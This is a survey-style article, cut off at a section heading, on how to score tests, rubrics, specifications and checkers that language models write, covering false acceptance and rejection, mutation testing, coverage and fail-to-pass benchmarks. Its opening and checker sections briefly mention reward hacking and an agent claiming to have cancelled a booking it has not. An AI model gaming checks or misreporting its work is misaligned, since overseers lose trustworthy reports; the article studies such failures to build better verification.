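# Scoring the tests, rubrics and specifications that AI systems write

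## What it takes to judge a test, a rubric or a specification

A success criterion is a stated check that determines whether a piece of work counts as done or good. Examples include an exam's marking scheme and the automatic tests a programmer runs before releasing a change. People used to write nearly all such criteria, but large language models (LLMs), the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write many of them, often to check another model's work. A coding agent, which is a model that can edit files and run programs, usually writes its own tests to see whether a repair has worked. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes training set-ups in which agents generate both practice tasks and the programs that determine which attempts earn a reward.

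Errors in a test, rubric or specification spread into whatever relies on it. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) points out that a system that improves itself by keeping whatever passes a check will end up optimising for any flaw in that check, a form of reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the intended work). Anyone who lets a model write the check therefore needs a way to measure how well the check separates good work from bad.

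### Setting a criterion and meeting one

Most benchmarks do not measure this ability, because they supply the criterion. SWE-bench, a widely used test of coding ability, is typical. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that each problem comes from a real bug report or feature request. The model gets the report or request and the code as it stood before the change, and its solution passes if it satisfies hidden tests from the project's history. A model can therefore do very well without writing down what would count as a correct solution. *EverydayBench* (2026), which covers everyday requests such as help with moving from Florida to Minnesota, relies on human curators to write its criteria. The work involved is considerable, because they revise each criterion until valid alternative outcomes pass and known failures lose marks.

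Someone solving a task needs only one valid solution, but a check, as Yin and colleagues put it, has to accept all valid solutions and reject invalid ones. Its writer must therefore work out which features of a good answer the task requires and which can vary. Zhang and colleagues add two practical difficulties. First, the requirements can go beyond the text of the task. For example, company policy may require an agent handling a refund to ask for confirmation first, even if the request doesn't mention it. Second, a programmer can find mistakes in a program by running tests, but the writer of a check usually has nothing to run it on because the attempts it will judge don't exist yet.

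Models have scored much lower at writing specifications than at writing code. *VeriContest* (2026) gave models competitive-programming problems and asked for either a program or a formal statement of what the program must do. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 97.51% of the programs and 57.16% of the statements. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 95.43% and 27.24%, and the open model Qwen 3.6 scored 82.50% and 0.40%. Part of this gap may only reflect models' much weaker grasp of formal specification languages than of ordinary code. However, *CodeSpecBench* (2026) used specifications in ordinary Python, and writing them was still significantly harder than writing code across 15 models.

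The abilities are related to some extent. GPT-5.5 came first on both *VeriContest* tasks, and *SWT-Bench* (Mündler, Müller and colleagues, 2024) found that performance at repairing bugs generally correlates with performance at writing tests that reproduce them. The correlation did not hold for individual bugs, however, and the paper concluded that the two are distinct tasks of different difficulty.

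The hard part of a test seems to be the expected answer. *Nexus* (2025) had GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, write tests from descriptions of programming problems, and traced each faulty test to its cause. On six of the seven problem sets, between 80% and 91% of the faulty tests had a sensible input but a wrong expected result. A similar problem appears outside code. In *RubricBench* (2026), models judged answers using grading criteria. Replacing model-written criteria with human-written ones raised accuracy by about 27 percentage points, with the judging model and procedure unchanged.

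### Four kinds of criterion

A *test suite* is a set of small programs that run some code and check whether it does what it should. Each test has an input and an *oracle*, which specifies the correct result. In *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, Mughal and Bilal (2026) use the example of a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. One test runs it on 1900 and asserts that the answer is false, because a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400.

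A *rubric* is a list of criteria in ordinary language, sometimes weighted, which a person or an *LLM judge* (a language model used as a grader) applies one at a time. In an invented example from *RubricCraft* (2026), a user asks for a Total column on one sheet of a sales workbook, with the other sheets left alone. The rubric has three criteria: the column exists, each total equals the sum of its row, and no other sheet has changed. The last criterion is ambiguous if an attempt restyles another sheet without altering its numbers, because the verdict then depends on what the judge counts as a change.

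A *specification* is a formal statement of what a program must do. Its preconditions say which inputs the program must handle, and its postconditions say what must be true of the result. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) discusses a function that must return a sorted copy of a list without altering the original. A specification for it would have two postconditions: the result holds the same items in ascending order, and the original list is unchanged. These cover every list, whereas a test covers only the lists its writer thought of.

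A *checker*, which papers often call a verifier, is a program that reads what an agent left behind and returns pass or fail. If the task is to cancel a flight booking, the checker might compare the airline's database before and after the agent's work. Zhang and colleagues give the database precedence over the conversation because an agent can write that it has cancelled a booking when it has not.

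### False acceptance and false rejection

All four kinds deliver a verdict on a *candidate*, meaning one attempted solution, and the verdict can be wrong in two ways.

| | The candidate is correct | The candidate is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The criterion passes it** | correct acceptance | false acceptance |
| **The criterion fails it** | false rejection | correct rejection |

A small example illustrates both errors. A shop charges 5 for delivery on orders under 50 and nothing on orders of 50 or more. Order totals are whole numbers. A program takes the total and returns the delivery fee. If the total is negative, the program must stop with an error, but the shop doesn't specify the wording of the error message.

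Suppose a model writes a weak suite with only two tests, one checking that delivery is free for an order of 60 and the other that it costs 5 for an order of 10. The tests cover both the free and the charged case, so every line that computes the fee runs, but a program that wrongly charges at exactly 50 still passes. Suppose another model writes an over-strict suite. It sensibly tests totals of 10, 49, 50 and 60, but it also requires a total of −1 to produce the exact message "negative total". The results for three candidate programs follow.

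| Candidate program | Correct? | Weak suite | Over-strict suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free from 50 up; error reads "negative total" | yes | passes | passes |
| Free only above 50; error reads "negative total" | no | passes (false acceptance) | fails |
| Free from 50 up; error reads "total must be 0 or more" | yes | passes | fails (false rejection) |

The fix is to keep the tests at 49 and 50 and to require an error of the right type, however it is worded. Zhang and colleagues give the same advice to agents that write checkers, which is to make each comparison as loose as possible while still separating correct results from incorrect ones.

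People write over-strict tests too. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a SWE-bench task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. The bug report said that a function ignored one of its settings. The hidden test required a warning whose exact wording the developers had agreed on in a discussion the model could not see. OpenAI had 93 programmers screen 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, and they flagged 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. That figure is probably too high, because three people reviewed each task and OpenAI kept the most severe label.

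The screening led to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that the reviewers considered sound. In 2026 OpenAI audited 138 of these that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and found material faults in the tests or the task description in 59.4%. The 138 were not a random sample, but the faulty ones alone make up about 16% of the full set. In one case the tests imported a function by a name that the task never mentioned, so many valid fixes failed before any test of their behaviour ran.

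People also make the opposite mistake. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor, are broken. Some have tests that require details the prompt doesn't mention, and others have tests so thin that incomplete fixes pass. Human reviewers chose thin tests as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in a review that relied on AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgment. Tests that check too little may be easier to overlook than tests that check too much, because people don't complain when their work passes.

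### Why one rate is not enough

Judging a criterion requires measuring both how often it accepts wrong work and how often it rejects good work. A useless criterion can get the first rate to zero by rejecting everything, or the second to zero by accepting everything.

Yin and colleagues use a score that prevents both tricks from working. It is the percentage of correct candidates that a check accepts, plus the percentage of wrong candidates that it rejects, minus 100. A perfect check scores 100, and one that always gives the same verdict scores 0. On the three delivery programs, the weak suite accepts both correct programs but fails to reject the wrong one, so it scores 100 + 0 − 100 = 0, the same as a suite with no tests. The over-strict suite accepts one of the two correct programs and rejects the wrong one, so it scores 50 + 100 − 100 = 50. These scores depend heavily on the candidates.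 If we add a program that charges everybody 5, which the weak suite catches, the weak suite's score also rises to 50.

Criteria that reject everything are a common failure in practice. Yin and colleagues had 19 models write checkers for agent tasks and ran the checkers on hidden candidates. Depending on the model, the checkers rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of wrong candidates but accepted only 21.1% to 70.2% of correct ones, so someone who saw only the first figure would think the checkers were fairly good. Among the nine models for which the researchers could break the results down by task, checkers that rejected every candidate produced 87.9% to 96.0% of the false rejections.

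Test suites show the same imbalance. In *SWEPATCHTEST*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran suites written by coding agents on tens of thousands of repairs. GPT-5.6-sol's suites caught the largest share of wrong repairs, 88.57%, but accepted only 50.20% of the correct ones.

How much each error matters depends on what the criterion is for. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) contrasts their effects in training. False acceptance can reinforce outputs that fail the rubric. False rejection withholds credit from good outputs, which can slow learning but does not reward failure. This is a reason to tolerate some strictness in a training signal, but a model learns nothing from a checker that rejects everything. In a benchmark, false rejections understate a system's ability and false acceptances overstate it. A single combined score hides which error a criterion makes more often,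 so the two rates are worth reporting separately.

The same term can have different meanings in this literature. In *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, a "false positive" is a false rejection, because a positive there means that a criterion is unmet. In *VerifierBench*, the false-positive rate for attacks is the share of cheating solutions that a checker accepts, so a false positive is a false acceptance. "Completeness" also has two meanings. In an older software-testing convention, an oracle is complete if it accepts everything correct, whereas a specification is complete if it rules out everything wrong.

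### The oracle problem

Every score so far assumes that somebody already knows which candidates are correct. That is easy for the delivery fee, whose rule fits in a sentence, but not for most software. Testers faced this difficulty long before language models, and Barr, Harman and colleagues surveyed decades of work on it in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (2015). The oracle problem is the challenge of distinguishing a system's correct behaviour from potentially incorrect behaviour for a given input. They define the quality of a real oracle by comparing it with a "ground truth", an imaginary oracle that always gives the right answer. A real oracle is sound if it accepts only what the ground truth accepts, and complete if it accepts everything the ground truth accepts. They add that the ground truth is unknowable in all but the most trivial cases, and that where automatic methods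 can't supply an answer, the last source of information is a human.

Language models have made oracles easier to produce without changing this. Mughal and Bilal suggest asking what one would cite to defend an oracle's verdict, and they sort the answers into seven kinds: a written specification, the current code, a separate implementation, an earlier version, a person's criteria, the model's own knowledge, or a plain sign of trouble such as a crash. Of the 83 studies in their review, just over half reached a verdict without a specification. The danger is clearest when the verdict rests on the current code. If a model writes tests to match the faulty delivery program, one of them will assert that an order of 50 costs 5 to deliver. That test would catch a later change in behaviour, but it would also fail a corrected program.

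Scoring a criterion therefore needs some stand-in for the ground truth. Researchers use five:

- Planted faults. Someone takes a program accepted as correct, makes copies with one small fault in each, and counts how many copies the criterion rejects (the mutation score).
- Real bugs. A project's history holds the code before and after a repair, and a good test should fail on the old version and pass on the new one.
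- Labelled candidates. The criterion judges a collection of attempts, some correct and some wrong, whose status its writer never sees.
- Experts' rubrics. Where no program can settle the matter, a rubric by someone who knows the field serves as the point of comparison.
- Proof. For a formal specification, a proof can show that it allows exactly the same results as a trusted one, on every input and not just on a sample.

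None of these covers everything. A planted fault can expose false acceptance but not false rejection, because the candidate really is wrong. Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues' *OASIs*, a tool for improving oracles in Java programs, therefore pairs planted faults with a separate search for correct behaviour that the oracle rejects. The stand-ins can also be wrong. Before scoring any models, Yin and colleagues audited the official checkers of the benchmarks they drew tasks from, and had to discard 45 of 267 tasks because of confirmed defects. In 35 of those 45, the official program counted tests as passed when they had never run.

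## Scoring tests with planted faults and real bugs

Planting faults takes less work than most ways of scoring a test suite, because it needs only one trusted program. Testers call the method mutation testing and have used it since the late 1970s. The procedure has four steps.

1. Run the suite on the trusted program. Every test has to pass, so a person or a tool first repairs or removes any that fail.
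2. Copy the program many times and make one small change in each copy. Typical changes turn "at least" into "more than" or a plus into a minus, alter a constant, or delete a statement. Each changed copy is a mutant.
3. Run the suite on every mutant. If any test fails, the suite has rejected that mutant, or "killed" it in testers' jargon. If every test passes, the mutant survives.
4. Divide the number of rejected mutants by the total number of mutants. The result is the mutation score.

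A survivor is worth reading as well as counting, because it is a specific changed program that the suite would pass.

### Six faults in the delivery fee

Order totals in the delivery program are whole numbers, and the weak suite tests only orders of 10 and 60. The table gives the fee that the correct program and each of six mutants would charge.

| Program | Fee at 10 | Fee at 50 | Fee at 60 | Weak suite |
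|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: free from 50 up | 5 | 0 | 0 | passes |
| Free only above 50 | 5 | 5 | 0 | passes |
| Rule reversed | 0 | 5 | 5 | rejects |
| Fee of 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | rejects |
| Free orders charged 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 | rejects |
| Free from 51 up | 5 | 5 | 0 | passes |
| Free above 49 | 5 | 0 | 0 | passes |

The suite rejects three of the six mutants, a score of 50%. But no test could tell the mutant "free above 49" from the original, because for whole numbers "above 49" and "50 or more" mean the same thing. Testers call this an equivalent mutant and try to leave such cases out of the count. Without it, the weak suite scores three out of five, or 60%. Adding a third test at exactly 50 would raise the score to five out of five.

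"Free only above 50" and "free from 51 up" are also duplicates, the same program in different words, so counting both gives one mistake double weight. If we drop one, the weak suite's score rises to three out of four, or 75%, but only because the suite missed both copies. Dropping a duplicate of a mutant that the suite catches would lower the score. The same two tests can therefore score 50%, 60% or 75%, depending on how carefully someone has cleaned up the mutants.

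The cleaning is hard to automate. In *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) remove a mutant as a duplicate only if its text matches the original program or another mutant, so they would keep both of these. Whether two mutants are duplicates can also depend on which inputs the program has to handle. If the shop priced in cents, the pair would treat an order of 50.50 differently, and an order of 49.50 would make "free above 49" a real fault.

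Equivalent mutants are a harder problem because no algorithm can decide in general whether two programs always behave alike. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (Kiele, Saad and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that 5–20% of mutants are equivalent. If 15% of the mutants are equivalent and nobody removes them, a perfect test suite scores 85%.

A perfect score doesn't rule out false rejection, because the over-strict suite also rejects all five genuine mutants. Measuring false rejection requires other correct programs, such as those in a pool of whole candidate solutions.

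### Why coverage misleads

Coverage, a more common score for a suite, measures how much of the program the tests run. Line coverage is the share of lines that run at least once. Branch coverage is the share of decision outcomes that occur, so full coverage of an "if" needs one test where its condition holds and another where it doesn't. Neither depends on whether the tests check the result. If the weak suite had no assertions and only ran the program at 10 and 60, its coverage would stay the same but its mutation score would fall to zero.

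*Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports an extreme case in which Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, wrote tests that ran every line and branch of a short Java program but rejected only 4% of the mutants.

Another of their programs, which checks whether a date is valid, shows how tests can run a line without testing it properly. For 30-day months such as April, one line rejects any day below 1 or above 30. A mutant changes "below 1" to "1 or below", so it wrongly rejects 1 April. The model tended to test day 0 and days from 2 upwards, which both versions treat alike. These tests all run the line, but only a test on the first of a 30-day month would catch the mutant.

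The same paper compared tools on 100 harder Java programs. Tests from EvoSuite, an older tool that searches for inputs that raise coverage, ran 99.0% of the lines and rejected 58.9% of the mutants. Tests from MutGen, the paper's own tool, ran 98.4% of the lines and rejected 89.1% of the mutants.

With recent models, coverage on easy programs is so high that it no longer separates one model from another. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (Al-Ahmad, Harshvardhan and colleagues, 2026), ten model configurations, including versions of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, wrote test suites for 100 Python classes using four prompts. Coverage was at or near its ceiling for every combination of model and prompt. Mutation scores ranged from 90.2% to 96.2% across the configurations, while human-written suites scored 88.3%.

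That doesn't show that the models write better tests than people. The researchers scored only suites that ran to completion, and the human suites did so for 82 of the 100 classes, more than the models' suites did. For example, a model whose suites ran for only 60 classes but rejected 95% of the mutants there would have a higher mutation score than the people. But if every class had the same number of mutants, that model would have rejected 57% of all the mutants and the people's suites 72%.

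Coverage drops sharply on harder programs. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLMs for Unit Test Generation from Real-World Functions*, collected 3,909 Python functions with complicated branching, leaving out any whose tests they found in public training data. Twelve models averaged 45.10% statement coverage (nearly the same as line coverage) and a mutation score of 40.21%. On an older, simpler benchmark, their coverage was about twice as high, at 92.18%, but their mutation score was only 49.69%. Coverage alone would greatly overstate how much better the tests were on the simpler programs.

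### Rule-based and model-written mutants

Most mutation tools create mutants by applying fixed rules. This is fast and takes little compute, but many of the mutants don't run, and many others are so obvious that almost any test catches them. Language models can write mutants instead.

Kiele and colleagues compared the two approaches on 164 short Python problems. Each problem had a small set of about eight tests on average and an extended set roughly 80 times as large. The researchers counted a mutant as useful if it passed the small set but failed the extended one, since it must be a genuine fault that the small set misses.

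The rule-based tool mutmut made 2,841 mutants, of which 126 (4.4%) were useful. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote one mutant for each of 164 problems. It produced 20 useful mutants (12.2%) when given only the problem and the correct program, and 144 (87.8%) when also given the small test set and told to write mutants that pass it.

These percentages make the rule-based tool look worse than it is, because it produced 126 useful mutants to Gemini's 144. The main difference is how many useless mutants someone has to run and sort through. The gap in computing time was moderate. GPT-5.1 Codex Mini, when shown the tests, took 36.6 seconds per useful mutant, and mutmut took 54.0.

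Model-written mutants also exposed gaps in the extended tests. One of the researchers read all 65 of Gemini's mutants that passed both test sets, on these problems and a second benchmark. The researcher judged that 49 were real faults and only 9 were equivalent. The rest relied on ambiguities in the problem.

Showing a model the tests when it generates mutants is a good way to find gaps in the tests, but it makes the mutants unsuitable for a mutation score. The model picks mutants that the suite misses, so even a good suite will score badly. A fair comparison between suites needs mutants generated without access to any of the suites.

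Mutants are also more useful if they resemble real bugs. Wang, Deng and colleagues measure this by comparing which tests fail. They divide the number of tests that fail on both the mutant and the real bug by the square root of the number that fail on the mutant times the number that fail on the bug. If the bug makes tests A and B fail and the mutant makes B and C fail, the result is 1/√(2 × 2) = 0.5. A value of 1 means that the same tests fail on both. Their system, SMART, gives a model examples of similar real bugs and trains it on mutants that behave like real bugs. On 1,991 Java bugs, its mutants averaged 0.38, compared with 0.26 for an earlier model-based method, so even the improved mutants usually made a rather different set of tests fail.

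Model-written mutants can include many equivalent ones, although Wang, Deng and colleagues treat these as rare enough to ignore when they calculate a score. In *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta*, Foster, Harper and colleagues (2025) checked 381 model-written mutants by hand and found that 36% were equivalent. In most of these, the model had only added a comment, sometimes one describing a bug that wasn't there. Once the researchers stripped out added comments, a filter combining simple text comparison with a language model found 96% of the equivalent mutants, and 95% of those it flagged were equivalent. Anyone who uses model-written mutants should therefore check a sample by hand before trusting the score.

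### Writing tests to catch surviving mutants

Surviving mutants can also guide a model's next tests. MutGen gives the model the surviving mutants, prompts it for tests that would catch them, tries to repair any new tests that fail on the original program, and repeats. On the date program, this raised the score to 100% in two rounds, while a plain prompt reached 53% and was still there after four rounds. Across two sets of programs, MutGen scored 89.5% and 89.1%, compared with 77.9% and 69.9% for the same model with a plain prompt.

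Some of that gain may come from tailoring the tests to the mutation tool, because the same tool supplied both the feedback and the final score. The paper leaves evaluation on real bugs for later work. Some kinds of mutant remained hard to catch. On the easier set of programs, after four rounds, the tests caught 97.5% of mutants that reversed a condition but only 69.2% of those that removed a call to a function with no return value. Removing such a call may not change the program's output, in which case a test has to check for some other effect.

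Meta used the approach at a much larger scale to guard against privacy faults. Foster and colleagues describe a system called ACH that ran on 10,795 Android classes from products including WhatsApp and Instagram. ACH used separate prompts to have a model write a fault resembling a past privacy bug, judge whether the change altered the code's behaviour, and write a test that would pass on the original code and fail on the faulty copy. It kept a test only if the test caught a fault that no existing test caught.

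This produced 571 tests. Engineers at WhatsApp and Messenger reviewed 191 of them for usefulness and accepted 73%. But of the tests they rated for relevance, they judged only 36% to be possibly or definitely related to privacy. Of the 571 tests, 277 added no line coverage, so a team that kept only tests that raise coverage would have discarded nearly half.

### Raw and normalized scores

A mutant can survive because the tests never ran the changed code, or because they ran it without checking its effect. The raw mutation score divides by all mutants, so it counts both cases against the suite. The normalized score divides only by the mutants whose changed code the tests ran.

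Suppose a suite for the delivery program has a single test, at 10. It rejects two of the five genuine mutants, the reversed rule and the fee of 6. It reaches the two that change the threshold but doesn't reject them, and it never reaches the fifth, which is in the line that handles free orders. The suite's raw score is two out of five, or 40%. Its normalized score counts only the four mutants the test reaches, so it is two out of four, or 50%.

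In practice the gap can be larger. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) reports one score as 26.09% over all mutants and 41.38% over those that the tests reached. Its tool, Stryker, also counts mutants that run past the time limit as rejected, so the number of rejections depends on the tool's settings. Published mutation scores are hard to compare unless the papers report which mutants were counted and what settings were used.

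### Does the score predict finding real bugs?

Planted faults matter only as a substitute for programmers' real mistakes, and several older studies found them a reasonable one. *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018) summarises earlier work in which carefully chosen mutants gave a good indication of how well a suite finds real faults. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021) drew on a dataset of almost 15 million mutants and on past fixes of serious faults. It concluded that if developers had used mutation testing on the changes that introduced those faults, it would have reported a surviving mutant that could have prevented the bug.

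Test suites become markedly better at revealing faults only once their mutation scores are high, according to earlier research that *Selecting Fault Revealing Mutants* (2018) cites. Raising a score from 40% to 50% may therefore help much less than raising it from 85% to 95%.

In 2014, however, Laura Inozemtseva and Reid Holmes found that coverage was a much weaker guide to a suite's mutation score when they compared suites of the same size. In 2018 Mike Papadakis and colleagues reported a similar result for mutation scores and real bugs. Larger suites reach more code, reject more mutants and find more bugs, so these measures can rise together even when one is not a good guide to another.

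In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) repeated both analyses on tests written by language models. They took 318 buggy methods (functions that belong to a class) from 17 projects in Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from open-source Java projects that contains the code before and after each repair. They tested 11 models, two of them both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 13 settings. The models included Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and GPT-4.1, all of which newer models have since overtaken.

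Each model wrote one suite from the buggy version of each method and another from the fixed version, for a total of 8,268 suites and 101,123 tests. The researchers counted a bug as found if at least one test in a suite failed on the buggy version and passed on the fixed one. For the main analysis, they used the suites written from fixed code, as in regression testing, where the code already works and the tests are meant to catch future mistakes.

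The researchers first treated each setting as one data point and checked whether models with higher average scores also found more bugs. This relationship was much clearer for some scores than for others.

| Average score for each model setting | Correlation with share of real bugs found |
|---|---|
| Raw mutation score | 0.863 |
| Normalized mutation score | 0.493 (not statistically significant) |
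| Branch coverage | 0.861 |
| Statement coverage | 0.617 |

A correlation of 1 would mean the two measures rise together in a perfectly straight line. The correlation for the raw mutation score is strong, but with 13 points the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6 to 0.96, and some of the points come from versions of the same model. The correlation remained strong when the researchers fixed the number of tests per suite, at 0.702 with three tests, 0.695 with five and 0.833 with ten.

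The raw score may have done better than the normalized one because a test can't find a bug in code it never reaches, and only the raw score is lower when a suite leaves code unreached. This may also explain why branch coverage did about as well. Another possible reason is that models whose tests reach more branches also tend to write better checks, even though coverage is a poor guide to whether a particular suite checks its results.

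The researchers also looked at each model separately. They repeatedly drew batches of 100 methods with the suites that one model had written for them, and checked whether more bugs were found in batches with higher mutation scores. Here, however, the correlation was weak (below 0.4) for every model. When they pooled the suites from all models, the correlation was around 0.5 for average scores.

These results support using the raw score to choose between models. They give little reason to think that if one model's suites score 90% for method A and 70% for method B, the suite for A is much more likely to catch a real bug. They also don't show whether improving the suite for B would help, because the batches from a single model differed mainly in which methods they included. Testing that would require several suites of different quality for the same method.

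Zhao and colleagues found little sign that suite size explained their results. In the pooled data, the correlation between the number of tests and the mutation score was close to zero. They think older studies found otherwise partly because those studies built their suites by drawing tests at random from a whole project. Each extra test is then likely to check something new, so larger suites do better almost automatically. By contrast, a model writing tests for one method may write more because the method is more complicated.

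### When the writer sees buggy code

So far the tests have come from working code. But people often ask a model for tests because they suspect that the code doesn't work, and then the same procedure can reward the wrong tests.

Zhao and colleagues give an example from a Java library. The function `StringUtils.equals` should check whether two pieces of text have the same contents, even if they are stored in different types of object, such as a String and a StringBuilder. The fixed version returns true for a String and a StringBuilder that both contain "abc". The buggy version returns false because it relies on a comparison that accepts only another String. Given the fixed code, a model wrote a test asserting that the result was true, but given the buggy code, it wrote a test with the same input asserting that the result was false.

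The second test would fail on the corrected code, as would the earlier test that matched the faulty delivery program. A mutation score wouldn't expose this problem. Mutation testing first requires every test to pass on the starting program, so if that program has a bug, any test that reveals the bug is discarded.

The score can even reward a wrong test. Suppose the delivery program starts with a bug that makes delivery free only for orders above 50, when it should also be free for an order of exactly 50. A correct test of that order fails on this program and is removed, while a mistaken test that expects a delivery charge of 5 passes and is kept. A standard mutation then changes "above 50" to "50 or more", which happens to fix the bug. The mistaken test fails on this mutant, so the suite gets credit for rejecting the only correct program in the set.

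For this reason, Zhao and colleagues did not calculate mutation scores for suites written from buggy code. They checked coverage, but it correlated weakly with finding the bug, both within and across models. A model can write tests that run every line of a faulty method and still assert that the faulty results are right.

An earlier experiment by Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), reported in *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*, measured how much buggy code harms the tests. Eleven models wrote tests from a description of each task and either correct or incorrect code. On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, the share of tests with the right expected result was 80.4% when the models saw correct code and 57.1% when they saw incorrect code. The share of bugs the tests found fell from 87.4% to 75.0%. Coverage fell less, from 98.4% to 91.7%, so it was a weak indicator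 that the tests had got worse.

On 41 examples from real projects, the tests found 13.5% of the bugs when the models saw correct code and 7.1% when they saw the buggy version. The sample is small and the models are now old, so these rates are weak evidence of what current models can do. Adding a written description of the task may be a partial remedy, since it improved the expected results and helped the tests find more bugs. The description gives the model some basis for expecting a different result from the one the code produces.

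Some tools push a model to make its tests match the code. When one of MutGen's tests expects one value and the program returns another, the repair prompt tells the model to replace the expected value with the returned one. If the test asserts "true" and fails, the model is told to assert "false" instead. These rules fix mistaken tests only if the program is correct, which Wang, Xu and colleagues openly assume. With the buggy `StringUtils.equals`, they would turn the correct test into the faulty one. ACH has a similar limit, since it keeps only tests that pass on the current code.

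But models don't always follow the code they see. *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution* (Haroon, Khan and Gulzar, 2026) took short public programs and made a small edit to each that changed its behaviour. It then asked eight models for tests of the changed version without describing what it should do. One program counted the distinct strings in a list, and the edit made it ignore the last one. GPT-5.2 wrote a test that expected the answer 10, as in the original program, although the edited program returned 9. Across all the programs, 23,977 tests failed on the changed code, and 23,737 of them passed on the original while running the part that had changed.

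Haroon and colleagues treat this as a failure because they regard the edited program as the new requirement. They suspect the models were repeating patterns from programs seen in training. But if the edit had been an accident, those tests would have caught it. Nothing in the code shows whether a change was deliberate, so judging the tests requires an outside statement of what the program should do.

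The experiment also raises a problem for benchmarks that use well-known programs. A model that has memorised the original can write good tests for a buggy copy without working out the intended behaviour, and it may do much worse on private code.

### Choosing how to run the test

The choice of scoring method depends mainly on whether anyone can confirm that the program is correct. If someone can, and the tests are meant to protect the program from future mistakes, mutation testing is suitable and the criterion writer can be shown the code. To compare models, researchers should have them all write tests for the same programs, compute a raw score for each program and average those scores, so that a few long programs with many mutants don't dominate. In the study by Al-Ahmad and colleagues, the choice of model explained only about 2% of the variation in mutation scores, and the prompt about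 0.6%. Differences between the programs probably account for much of the rest, so two models tested on different programs could easily be ranked in the wrong order.

Results should account for test suites that don't run, either by scoring them zero or by reporting the share that ran next to the mutation score. The second option also shows whether a model is weak at writing working code or at choosing what to check. The report should also give the mutation tool and its settings, and explain how timeouts and unreached code were handled and how equivalent and duplicate mutants were checked for. If the criterion writer used surviving mutants to improve its tests, the final score should come from mutants it has not seen, preferably made by a different tool.

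Reading the survivors is more useful than the percentage when deciding whether to rely on a particular suite. A survivor that charges delivery on an order of exactly 50 shows which test is missing, while one that only changes the wording of a log message may not matter.

If the code may already be wrong, the evaluation should use real bugs with known repairs. The criterion writer gets the buggy version and a description of what the program should do, and the scorer runs the resulting tests on both the buggy and repaired versions. Zhao and colleagues' rule, under which one good test is enough, suits research into whether a model can expose a bug at all, but it is too lenient for a suite that will accept or reject other people's work. Under that rule, a suite with one test that finds the bug and nine that fail on the repaired program would count as a success, even though it would reject the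 correct repair. A suite that will judge other people's work should pass in full on the repaired version, and at least one of its tests should fail on the buggy one. Where possible, the bugs should also be newer than the model's training data, which may include the developers' own tests for older bugs, such as those in Defects4J.

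## Scoring tests against held-out correct and incorrect solutions

Running a test suite on solutions labelled correct or incorrect, and hidden from the suite's writer, directly measures how well the suite sorts right solutions from wrong ones. Suites need to do this in use because coding agents may produce dozens of different attempts at the same repair, some right and some wrong. Running a suite on a real bug before and after its repair shows only that it can tell one broken program from one working program.

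### One bug and one fix

Fail-to-pass scoring runs tests on the code before and after a fix. *SWT-Bench* (Mündler et al.) counts a success if at least one test fails before the developers' own fix and passes after it, and no test fails after it. The AI writing the tests never sees the fix.

Failing on the buggy code is the easier half of the definition to meet, because a test can also fail there if it contains a typing error or tries to load a file that doesn't exist. In 2024 the best system in the paper, a coding agent running on GPT-4, wrote tests that failed on the buggy code for 46.4% of 276 tasks, but it met the full definition for only 18.5%. The test's writer can check that it fails on the old code, but checking whether it failed for the right reason requires the hidden fix.

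*TDD-Bench Verified* (Ahmed, Hirzel and colleagues, 2024) describes fail-to-pass as necessary but not sufficient, and adds a measure of coverage. The score for each of its 449 tasks is the fail-to-pass result (0 or 1) multiplied by the share of the fix's deleted and added lines that the tests run. If a fix deletes two lines and adds six, a suite that meets the fail-to-pass condition and runs both deleted lines and four of the added ones scores 6/8, or 0.75. In practice, coverage changes the scores little, because model-written tests that met the fail-to-pass condition already covered more than 90% of the deleted and added lines, about as much as the developers' tests did.

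Both benchmarks use only the developers' own fix in scoring. As an example of what this misses, suppose the delivery program has a bug that makes delivery free only above 50, and a model writes two tests for the repair. One checks that delivery is free on an order of exactly 50. The other is too strict, again requiring the exact message "negative total".

| Program | Correct? | Suite's verdict |
|---|---|---|
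| Buggy version: free only above 50; error reads "negative total" | no | fails |
| Developers' fix: free from 50 up; error reads "negative total" | yes | passes |
| Another fix: free from 50 up; error reads "total must be 0 or more" | yes | fails (false rejection) |
| Another attempt: free from 40 up; error reads "negative total" | no | passes (false acceptance) |

The suite gets full marks for fail-to-pass. It also gets full marks for coverage because it runs the one line that the fix changed. But it misclassifies both of the other attempts.

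Tests that cause this kind of false rejection are easy to write by accident. Liang and colleagues give the example of a function that sorts records when the requirements don't say how to order ties. A test that expects tied records in one order will reject a correct program that puts them in another. Someone could write such a test without noticing by copying the expected list from the reference solution's output.

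Mündler and colleagues had an agent write both fixes and tests, and kept only the fixes that passed all of its tests. This more than doubled the share of fixes that were correct, to 47.8%, but it also discarded 80% of the correct fixes.

### Testing on agents' own attempts

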